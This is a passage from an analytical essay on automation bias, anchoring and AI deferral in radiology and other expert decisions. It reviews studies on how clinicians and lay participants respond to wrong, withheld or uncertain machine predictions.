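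This is close to what would happen if software wrongly labelled a scan as normal. But the readers didn't simply follow the software. For 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they raised fewer false alarms. Perhaps they had learned to dismiss marks. They may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both changes. If so, they would also have missed more of the cancers that the software marked correctly, whereas readers who relied on the marks would have found more of them.

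Cameras recorded that the readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second on the cancers that the software missed, down from 0.47. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues call their findings consistent with automation bias and urge caution in interpreting them. But the radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. A 6% drop in how often the gaze settles seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detected cancers. Looking less can also accompany better detection. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent less time on the unsuspicious parts of the breast and detected cancer more accurately.

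Experts may resist false alarms better than false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries, and the software sometimes reported one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the way Taib's experienced readers dismissed false marks. When software that clears normal scans is wrong, it gives false reassurance, and the same readers handled that badly.

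Wrong advice has misled experts in other studies. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they were given wrong predictions than when they were given none.

### Measuring the pull of an answer

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring and automation bias separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts did it again with an estimate from software. If $I$ is an expert's first estimate, $A$ the software's and $F$ her final one, the *weight of advice* is

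$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}.$$

The weight an expert gives the software's advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the software's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the software's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the shift towards the software's figure as anchoring. But they also report that giving advice about half the weight is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so the shift could be sensible averaging. The software made substantial errors on about half the images in this experiment, so equal weight may have been too much, but the weight alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

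The study used a stricter test for automation bias, counting the estimates where an expert had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in about 7% of all assisted estimates. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher, because the total includes cases where the software was right. But some experts would have crossed the threshold anyway, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the software than without it.

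Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary work than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the judgements they made, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. The mammography experiments show that experts can also be biased, though those experiments included far more wrong suggestions than routine screening would.

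### Why a "low-risk" label may make checking worse

In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists doing routine work spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the AI software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning. The software also let them list only the tagged examinations, to read quickly one after another. Normal scans are quicker to read anyway, and the software didn't record reading times in the comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the tag.

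Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the software's "normal" tag "may exploit automation bias", which they see as an advantage because radiologists might recall fewer healthy women. Their raw counts don't show such a reduction. A scan goes to a group discussion if either of its two radiologists finds it suspicious. This happened with 5.2% of the tagged examinations in the AI group and 5.1% of the examinations in the comparison group that the software rated as normal. Recalls were also slightly more common in the AI group, at 1.2% compared with 1.1%. Even if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, they didn't automatically accept it. For many women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other could raise a concern without having seen the tag.

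There are still good reasons to expect a low-risk label to weaken checking over time. One is that checking almost never finds a cancer. The German radiologists found one per 7,700 tagged examinations. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each, which adds up to more than 80 hours of reading for every cancer found. A radiologist who reads 100 tagged scans a day would go more than 15 working weeks, on average, between cancers. If she only glanced at the scans, she would notice no difference for most of that time, and probably not afterwards either, because a missed cancer comes to light much later.

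The effort of correcting a decision also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. On a sign-off screen, approving a normal report may take one click, while rejecting it means writing a new one. Time pressure also led the pathologists to give the software more weight. It didn't make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their new answers were further off.

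All this evidence comes from other tasks or from screening with two readers. The same pressures would plausibly wear down a radiologist who confirms a list of normal X-rays every day, but this is an inference.

### When following the machine is reasonable

For step 2 of their argument, Banerjee and colleagues cite *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). In the larger of its two experiments, 479 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, some alone and others with an AI's prediction. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% for people who saw its prediction.

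Collins objects to calling this a bias. Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen practice examples to match, but its accuracy in the test was about 60%. Participants who believed them had good reason to follow the AI. Anyone who follows a fairly reliable adviser will sometimes repeat its mistakes, and the only sure way to avoid that is to ignore the adviser. The participants also did better with the AI when it was right, which roughly offset the harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% with or without the AI.

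It's possible to work out when a reviewer improves on the machine. Let $m$ be the share of cases on which the machine is right, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and $u$ the share of its right answers that she overturns. For yes-or-no decisions, reviewing raises accuracy only if

$$c\,(1-m) > u\,m.$$

If a machine is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects half its mistakes, she must overturn fewer than about 2.6% of its right answers, or patients would be better off if she approved everything. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, when a machine is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do worse than the machine alone. Collins cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which the combination usually did worse than the better of the two. One explanation is that people who are responsible for a decision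 want to contribute to it.

There is also evidence that experts give machines too little weight. Rastogi and colleagues model anchoring as giving the machine's evidence a weight above 1, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave it a weight of only about a quarter.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, which favours the machine. In the German study, overruling the tag led to 95 recalls for each cancer found. Counting mistakes alone, the radiologists should have accepted every tag. But if missing a cancer is worse than recalling 94 healthy women, they were right to overrule it, and many patients would probably agree. Whether acceptance is "rational" therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who suffers it.

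A high rate of acceptance proves little about over-reliance. It would be stronger evidence if a reviewer accepted the machine's wrong answers as readily as its right ones even when the image showed the difference, or if she relied on it just as much after its error rate had visibly risen. Her reasons also matter, because a reviewer who becomes more confident without seeing anything new has not checked the machine's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists could revise their ratings after seeing AI output. Some changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. But those who only became more confident mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

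The losses must also outweigh the gains on a normal mix of cases. Suppose software misses 5 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection of those five falls from 71% to 39%, as in the British experiment. They then miss 1.6 more cancers per 100. Raising their detection of the other 95 by about 1.7 percentage points would make up for that loss. Over-reliance can therefore be severe on the cases the software gets wrong while the programme as a whole still finds more cancers.

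### Deciding first or taking more time

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and says this is the easiest way to protect against anchoring. The experimental results are mixed. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow wrong recommendations. But radiologists who worked this way also relied less on the AI's advice when it was more accurate than they were.

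Showing people a second opinion next to the AI's has a similar drawback. In the experiments of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw one followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. Letting them ask for a colleague's opinion when they wanted one avoided this in some cases. The way the machine presents its answer can also cancel the benefit of deciding first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants made a choice and then read why the AI's answer was better than theirs. They over-relied on the AI about as often as people who had seen its answer from the start.

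The German safety net puts a version of deciding first into routine use, because its warnings appear only after a radiologist has judged the scan. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%), so they didn't accept the warnings automatically. Only later diagnoses will show whether they were right to reject the other 1,156.

This works because the warnings are rare. With nominal sign-off, a radiologist who decides first has to read every X-ray properly before she sees that the software classified it as normal. The hospital would then lose most of the time it hoped to save, so the protection adds little work only where an expert was going to read every case anyway.

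More time helps reviewers less than one might expect. In their smaller experiment, with 47 online workers, Rastogi and colleagues reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25, though Collins notes that the trend was barely significant. In the larger experiment, when the AI was both unsure and wrong, participants were right 36.4% of the time if they had 18 seconds for every case and 37.5% if they had 25 seconds for the cases on which it was unsure. Also telling them that the AI was unsure raised this to 43.8%. People who had the same 25 seconds but never saw the AI's prediction were right 61.8% of the time.

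Rastogi and colleagues recommend giving reviewers more time for cases where the AI is unsure and as little as possible for cases where it is confident, because following the AI does less harm in the confident cases and may even help. They would still have a person look briefly at those cases in case the AI's confidence is misplaced. Their remedy for anchoring thus divides the work in much the same way as the design that Banerjee and colleagues cite them to argue against.

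## Experts alone with the deferred cases

The other objection concerns the cases that do reach an expert. When the machine abstains, Banerjee and colleagues argue, she has to resolve hard cases "completely unassisted", and mistakes become more likely. The argument needs three premises:

1. The deferred cases are the hardest.
2. The machine's output contains something useful about them.
3. Experts make worse decisions when they don't see it.

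Banerjee and colleagues call the setup "suboptimal" on these grounds and reserve "unsafe" for the loss of oversight. The milder word seems right. A radiologist who reads a deferred X-ray without the software's score is in the same position as before the hospital bought it. As long as she reads as well as she did then, she has only missed out on some help. The objection would be much stronger if dividing the cases made her worse at the hard ones, and automation researchers have suspected for decades that it can.

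### Leftover tasks in the control room

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, where automatic controls ran normal operation and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers who saw operators as unreliable automated as much as they could. This left operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and the designers might have given little thought to supporting operators in those tasks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the stronger claim that this support is often inadequate.

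A deferral policy leaves work to the expert case by case, so the cases may have nothing in common except the software's low confidence. A morning's deferred X-rays might include a blurred image and one of a patient with a badly curved spine.

Bainbridge also criticised the "Fitts list", the practice of giving people and machines the tasks that each does best. Drawing on earlier writers, she argued that it ignores how operators and computers work together, and how operators keep their skills and motivation. Learning to defer applies the same idea as the Fitts list, but with a separate calculation for every case.

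She also warned that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. One reason is that skills fade without practice, an effect that builds up as an expert handles a stream of deferred cases. Another is that a decision often depends on knowing what has happened so far. Plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who had to take over suddenly had no time for that. A doctor would have the same problem if software managed a patient for three days and then deferred. Radiologists reading a single X-ray mostly don't, because they get the same image and notes as they did before the software was introduced.

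Bainbridge's paper offers little support, though, for the view that machine advice is the remedy. She describes a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her five-page paper argues from other people's findings and contains no new experiment. It gives a good reason to worry about the tasks automation leaves to people, but leaves open what sort of support would help them.

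### Hard for the machine and hard for the expert

The deferral policy partly determines whether the deferred cases are the hardest. A confidence threshold defers the cases that are hard for the machine. Learning to defer with no penalty for asking the expert can instead send her easier cases and keep harder ones. In the earlier example with three cases, it sent her case A, which she gets right 99% of the time, and kept case B, the hardest of the three for both her and the machine.

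When a model defers cases that fall below a confidence threshold, experts are left with hard cases if the same cases are hard for both. This was true in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which used only images that the model had deferred. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. On ordinary images, a single volunteer had been right about 96% of the time.

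The machine's accuracy fell just as steeply. In a test set of about 150,000 images, it deferred 1,297. It would have been right on 57.7% of those and was right on 97.8% of the rest. Given that mix of right and wrong predictions, people with the participants' success rates would have been right on about 60% of the deferred images, only about two percentage points more than the machine. The participants were paid recruits who had practiced on only ten images, and experienced volunteers might have done better.

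Clinicians added much more in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Without any AI, they made the right treatment decision 76% of the time on cases where the model's predictions were mostly right and 62% of the time on cases where they were mostly wrong. The second group was harder for the clinicians too, but the model was right on only about 10% of those cases. This comparison overstates the clinicians' advantage, because the researchers chose these predictions for being wrong, and predictions chosen only for low confidence would have been right far more often.

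The overlap was even weaker in fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether statements were true and compared their unaided estimates with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The correlation was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The participants could look things up on the web, which may be one reason they went wrong on different statements than the model did. Radiologists who know a patient's history also have extra information, whereas participants who look at the same photograph as the model have little to add.

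An expert can also need help on a case where the machine is confident. In a radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions helped when the radiologist was uncertain and did harm when she was confident. A deferral policy based on the machine's confidence doesn't take her uncertainty into account. Under selective automation, she never sees the cases where the machine's confident predictions might have helped her.

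### What an uncertain prediction is worth

When a machine defers a case, its score is usually near the middle of its range, but that score can still be informative, depending on how common the finding is. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a calibrated model gives this patient a 50% chance of having it. The model could hardly be less certain, but its score raises the odds of the finding from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase, which is strong evidence. If half of all patients had the finding, the same score would leave the odds unchanged.

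Deferred cases in cancer screening are like the first example, so the machine's output often does contain useful information about them. But the expert may already have drawn much of that information from the same image, and radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse because they counted such overlapping information twice.

A score also gives more information than a verdict. Bondi and colleagues showed participants only "animal" or "no animal", without a probability. On the 1,297 deferred images, these verdicts were right 57.7% of the time, and always answering "no animal" would have been right 53.5% of the time, so the verdicts gave an expert very little help.

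The fact-checking experiment tested whether showing people the machine's uncertain assessments helps under actual selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues gave each participant eight statements under each of five designs. In two of the designs, the machine decided the statements on which it was confident, and the participant decided the rest either with or without its assessment. These two designs were about equally accurate, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant.

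When participants had to decide every statement, seeing the assessments did make them significantly more accurate. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the confident assessments, on statements that the machine would otherwise have decided itself. On the deferred statements, people were almost as accurate without the assessments as with them. The participants were members of the public judging short statements, so the finding may not hold for doctors, though it agrees with the radiology result.

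Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. The best design would still defer some statements, though far fewer, and the team would be only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people may have little to add, with or without help, on the few cases that a very good machine defers.

### Four messages about wildlife photographs

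Bondi and colleagues tested the usual assumption that people decide deferred cases as they would without a machine. They recruited 198 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them whether each of 80 photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The participants didn't know that the model had deferred all 80.

Each photograph came with one of four messages, and every participant saw 20 photographs with each:

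- no information about the model;
- a notice that the model had deferred;
- the model's prediction;
- the notice and the prediction together.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them and half contained an animal. They also varied which photographs came with which message. The table shows how often participants were right. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

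| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants were most accurate when they saw the notice without the prediction. Averaged over both columns, they were right on 60.4% of the photographs with the notice and 57.4% without it. Seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant.

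Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice led participants to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but this is a guess because they didn't record how long people looked. The notice also seems to have protected people from wrong predictions. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, significantly worse than chance. With the other three messages, including the one that combined the prediction with the notice, they did about as well as chance.

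Compared with no message, seeing the model's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. The loss was larger because participants already tended to be right on the photographs the model got right, so correct predictions could improve few answers. On the photographs the model got wrong, participants were close to guessing, and a wrong prediction could sway many of them. They were also more than twice as likely to go along with the model when their confidence was low.

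When half of the predictions are wrong, the losses from showing them outweigh the gains. The two would balance if the model were right on about 63% of the deferred photographs. In the large test set it was right on 57.7% of them, and at that rate seeing the prediction would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. Selecting equal numbers of right and wrong predictions therefore made them look more harmful than they would have been in the Serengeti, although they still would not have helped there.

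The participants also had reason to trust the model more than it deserved, because it was right in nine of the ten practice examples but only half the time in the test. The notice may have worked partly by warning them that the model's accuracy in practice was no longer a good guide.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would be the same with other data or with experts. They gave the survey to two people who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the interaction with the prediction looked somewhat different, and two people are too few to support any conclusion.

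The notice would also be less novel in a divided workflow. A radiologist whose list contains only deferred X-rays already knows that the software deferred each one, with or without a message on the screen. If the notice worked by making people concentrate harder on some photographs than on others, the benefit could fade once it applied to every case.

### Clinicians who saw only some of the predictions

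Jabbour and colleagues tested the same assumption with clinicians who worked in hospitals in nine American states and normally cared for patients with acute respiratory failure. The 45 written cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the diagnosis. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none of them. Pneumonia calls for antibiotics, heart failure for diuretics and COPD for steroids.

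Every clinician went through the same steps:

1. She diagnosed and treated three patients without any AI.
2. She read an introduction to the software. If she was in the group that would see deferrals, she had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".
3. She diagnosed and treated six more patients with the software's scores. For three of these patients, at least one score was faulty.

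One group of 125 clinicians saw every score, while the other 134 clinicians saw the deferral message in place of the faulty scores. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. To make the selection slightly imperfect, they also withheld a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the faulty scores.

| | No AI | Faulty predictions shown | Faulty predictions withheld |
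|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Seeing the faulty predictions made clinicians significantly worse by every measure in the table. When the predictions were withheld and clinicians saw the deferral message, unneeded treatments returned to their rate without AI. But clinicians still left out 42% of the treatments that patients needed, significantly more than the 31% left out by unaided clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues point out that withholding a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

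The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The gap between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the 55% estimate has a confidence interval from 40% to 69%, so the gap could be real or due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group against the unaided decisions and report no direct test of 55% against 50%. The claim that withholding bad predictions is better than showing them therefore depends on the size of the estimates, at least for treatment. The accuracy and error rates don't quite add up because they come from separate statistical models.

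Jabbour and colleagues named diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting any data. By that measure, withholding worked almost perfectly, with 62% of diagnoses correct compared with 63% for unaided clinicians. The paper reasonably concentrates on treatment, because that is what affects patients, but the planned outcome gives a more favourable view of deferral.

Because the unaided cases always came first, tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since the same clinicians did better on the later cases when the predictions were good. On those cases, treatment accuracy was 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the group with deferrals, up from 76% on the unaided cases.

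Jabbour and colleagues also did an exploratory subgroup analysis, without significance tests. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision support software, the share of needed treatments not given rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferrals. Among the 78 who had used it, the share barely changed, from 35% to 37%. Clinicians who had used such tools may have learned from them what a deferral means. But this group was also older and included a higher share of physicians and men, and any of those differences could explain the result.

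The study also compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. Faulty predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among the other clinicians. Withholding the predictions restored only 2 of the 10 points for physicians, but 13 of the 18 for the others. If this difference isn't due to chance, deferral helped the clinicians with longer training less. Both groups left out more of the needed treatments when they saw deferrals than when they worked without AI.

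The study provides limited evidence about separation of responsibilities because it tested selective advice. A clinician often saw the model's scores for two diagnoses when it deferred on the third, whereas under selective automation she would assess the whole patient without any scores. The study also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no working system could do. Real software would withhold low-confidence scores, including many correct ones, and would still show high-confidence mistakes. Finally, the clinicians answered online for a $50 gift card, with no patient waiting.

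### Silence taken as "nothing found"

The clinicians had confirmed that a deferral gave no information about the diagnosis, but many seem to have treated it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their result, and the figures support it better than one might expect.

The rate of needed treatments not given counts only conditions that the patient really had. For those conditions, a faulty score was nearly always "unlikely". Clinicians who saw faulty scores left out 41% of the needed treatments, and clinicians who saw the deferral message left out 42%. For patients who needed treatment, the message had about the same effect as a wrong "unlikely".

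If clinicians took the lack of an AI prediction to mean that a condition was unlikely, they should also have diagnosed fewer conditions that weren't there. False positive diagnoses did fall, from 28% without AI to 21% with deferrals, though this change could be due to chance. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%. The two changes roughly cancel out, so diagnostic accuracy could stay the same while the kind of mistake changed. Unneeded treatments didn't fall in the same way, so the explanation fits the diagnoses better than the treatments.

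Jabbour and colleagues also suggest *availability bias*, the tendency to think something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a score of 90 for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure is already thinking of pneumonia. Because pneumonia is enough to explain why the patient can't breathe, she may not look for another cause. Habit could add to this, since laboratory reports flag only abnormal values and clinicians may read a missing score as normal.

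This could reconcile the result with the wildlife experiment, where the deferral notice improved people's performance. Participants there answered one question per photograph, so there was no other prediction beside the missing one to make it look like a "no". The two studies also differ in who took part and how the researchers chose the cases, so whether the AI withheld some or all of its predictions for a case is only one possible explanation. The clinicians rated the patients as slightly more difficult when they saw deferrals, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. They had apparently noticed the warning, but it didn't lead to better decisions.

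Experts should interpret a deferral according to the policy that produced it. In the earlier example with 10,000 mammograms, a woman's chance of having cancer is 1% before the software reads her scan and 2.4% after it defers the scan. When software only clears normal images, its failure to clear one is some evidence of disease, so a radiologist would be wrong to take the lack of a result as reassurance.

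The same would be true of software that withheld its doubtful scores in the respiratory cases. Jabbour and colleagues set the cutoff between "unlikely" and "likely" so that the model labelled as many patients positive as actually had the disease, which was 8% for COPD. A patient whose score was at the cutoff therefore ranked above about 92% of the others. If software abstained near the cutoff, an abstention would mean that COPD was considerably more likely than usual. A clinician who took it to mean "nothing found" would withhold steroids from some of the patients most likely to need them.

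Telling experts what a deferral implies might prevent some of these mistakes. In the framework of Agarwal and colleagues, a person who gets a deferred case without an individual assessment still knows the average probability across all deferred cases. A hospital could display that average on the screen, for example by stating that one in 41 of the mammograms the software defers shows cancer. Nobody in these studies tested such a message on doctors. Jabbour and colleagues recommend formal training on deferrals, which is worth trying, although the clinicians in their study had ticked the right answer minutes before making the mistake.

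### When withholding is better than showing

If experts ignored the deferral message, withholding a prediction would cost only the good it might have done. Since they don't ignore it, a designer has to weigh two kinds of harm. Let $L$ be the percentage points of accuracy that an expert loses by seeing a wrong prediction, $G$ the points she gains by seeing a right one, and $S$ the points she loses by seeing a deferral message, all compared with working without AI. If a prediction has a chance $p$ of being right, withholding it instead of showing it saves $L - S$ points when it is wrong and costs $G + S$ when it is right. Withholding is better on average when

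$$p < \frac{L - S}{L + G}.$$

The table applies this to the clinicians' results, on the assumption that a deferral message reduces their performance equally whether the hidden prediction is right or wrong. The study didn't measure whether it does.

| | $L$ | $G$ | $S$ | Withhold if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, if silence had no effect | 12 | 5 | 0 | 71% |
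| Treatment, with the measured effect of silence | 12 | 5 | 7 | 29% |
| Diagnosis, with the measured effect of silence | 10 | 6 | 1 | 56% |

The usual simulations correspond to the top row, which assumes that withholding a prediction does no harm. Under that assumption, a model should withhold quite a lot of its predictions. When the measured harm is included, the model should withhold a prediction about treatment only if it is less than 29% likely to be right. A calibrated model that gives the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, so it would never withhold anything. With the figures for diagnosis, it would withhold only predictions that were little better than a coin toss. The estimates behind these limits are very imprecise, and the formula counts an untreated pneumonia as no worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Even so, the best policy depends heavily on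 whether a simulation includes the harm from withholding predictions, and most do not.

In the wildlife experiment, the notice helped, so $S$ was negative and the case for withholding was stronger. Designers can't tell in advance which of the two situations they are in, so they would have to measure how their own experts respond to their own message. They would also have to look at missed diagnoses separately, because these can rise while the average stays stable.

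Experts therefore don't always decide worse without the machine's output. People made more mistakes when they saw output that was mostly wrong, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, or no better than chance, as in the study by Bondi and colleagues. When the output was uncertain, as in fact-checking, they did about as well without it. The objection is right that abstention isn't a neutral way to hand back a case, but the clinicians' problem came more from how they interpreted the abstention than from lacking the machine's output.

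Banerjee and colleagues face the same choice with the guidance they propose instead. To prevent over-reliance, they suggest filtering out guidance when the model's uncertainty about it is too high. An expert who received a case without guidance would again be on her own, and might again conclude that there was nothing to find.

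## How a stream of deferred cases changes the expert

Learning to defer assumes that the expert's chance of being right on a case, $p_h(x)$, doesn't depend on which other cases she gets. She would have to read a given X-ray equally well in a list of mostly normal images and in a list of mostly abnormal ones, and as well after fifty difficult cases as at the start of the day. The deferral notice in the wildlife experiment changed people's accuracy just by telling them that the model had abstained. A deferral policy can also change it through the selection of cases, in at least four ways:

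- *Class balance.* Disease is more common among the deferred cases than among all cases, and people treat common findings differently from rare ones.
- *Expectations about the balance.* The expert expects a different mix from the one she gets and starts to doubt her own answers.
- *Fatigue.* Every case is difficult, so she tires sooner.
- *Skill.* She loses practice, or her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

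If any of these effects is large, switching the policy on makes its own estimate of the expert wrong.

### Which class ends up with the expert

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined the first two in *Too Much of the Same*. (Stefano Teso also co-wrote the original critique of separation.) They began with the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using training images of which only 3.21% showed one. They tried three deferral methods: a confidence threshold, a comparison of the classifier's confidence with predicted human error, and joint training. At 90% coverage, meaning that a tenth of all X-rays were deferred, the methods deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung.

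This is expected, because a model is less confident about classes that were rare in its training data. It also seems desirable, because the rare class most needs a doctor. Suppose collapsed lungs are as common in use as in training. Then 32 of 1,000 X-rays show one, and 12 to 16 of these are among the 100 deferred to the expert. The finding is about four or five times as common in her X-rays as in the full set, but most of hers still don't show it. The machine handles the other 16 to 20 collapsed lungs.

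The class balance of deferred cases can shift much further when the training data don't match the cases in use. For three other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data and retrained the models. With galaxy images, that class went from about half of the deferred images to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third. With tweets, it went from about half to 90% or more under all three. If software is trained where a disease is rare and used at a hospital where it is common, cases of that disease might likewise make up a larger share of those it defers.

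### Galaxies in uneven mixtures

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether such mixtures affect people. They recruited 300 members of the public online and analysed the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants knew that a model had deferred these images, but not how many of each kind to expect, and they got no feedback. One group saw 90% smooth galaxies, another saw 90% non-smooth, and a control group saw half of each. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the mixture but not in how hard the galaxies were to classify.

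The table shows how often participants were right. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Pesenti and colleagues report.

| Mixture | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies | All galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. In the main analysis, the mixture had no significant effect on its own ($p = 0.735$), but its interaction with the kind of galaxy was significant ($p < 0.001$). That analysis weights both kinds equally, and by that measure the three groups were right 74%, 75% and 72% of the time. But participants in the uneven groups saw the common kind nine times out of ten, so their actual scores dropped by nine or ten percentage points. A second model, which leaves out the kind of galaxy, found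 a significant effect of the mixture ($p = 0.007$).

A deferral policy that used the control group's accuracy on each kind of galaxy would overestimate both groups. It would predict a score of about 73% for the group with 90% smooth galaxies and about 77% for the group with 90% non-smooth galaxies, which are 8 and 11 points too high. Both errors are larger than the five-point advantage that was enough to send a case to the expert in the earlier example of learning to defer.

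Pesenti and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the *test-taker's effect*. A student who has ticked B five times in a row on a multiple-choice test begins to suspect a mistake, because such a run seems unlikely, and changes a correct answer. Similarly, someone who has called ten galaxies smooth may decide that the eleventh can't be smooth too. In both uneven groups, the longer a participant had been giving the same answer, the less likely she was to be right when she switched. The control group showed no such decline.

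This analysis was exploratory, and Pesenti and colleagues don't consider it conclusive. The paper's text and table also disagree on whether streak length mattered on average across the groups. A more serious problem is that switches after long streaks would be wrong more often even if nobody paid attention to streaks, which would account for some of the decline. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, long streaks consist mostly of "smooth" answers, so the switches that end them are mostly to "non-smooth". Because that group had so few non-smooth galaxies, only about 20% of its "non-smooth" answers were right, compared with about 98% of its "smooth" answers.

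The answers are better evidence of mistaken expectations. The group with 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of them smooth, and the group with 90% non-smooth galaxies called about 61% of them non-smooth. Both groups answered as if they expected a nearly even split.

### Why people miss rare targets

Research on visual search would have predicted the opposite result. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage, than when they are common. This is the *prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

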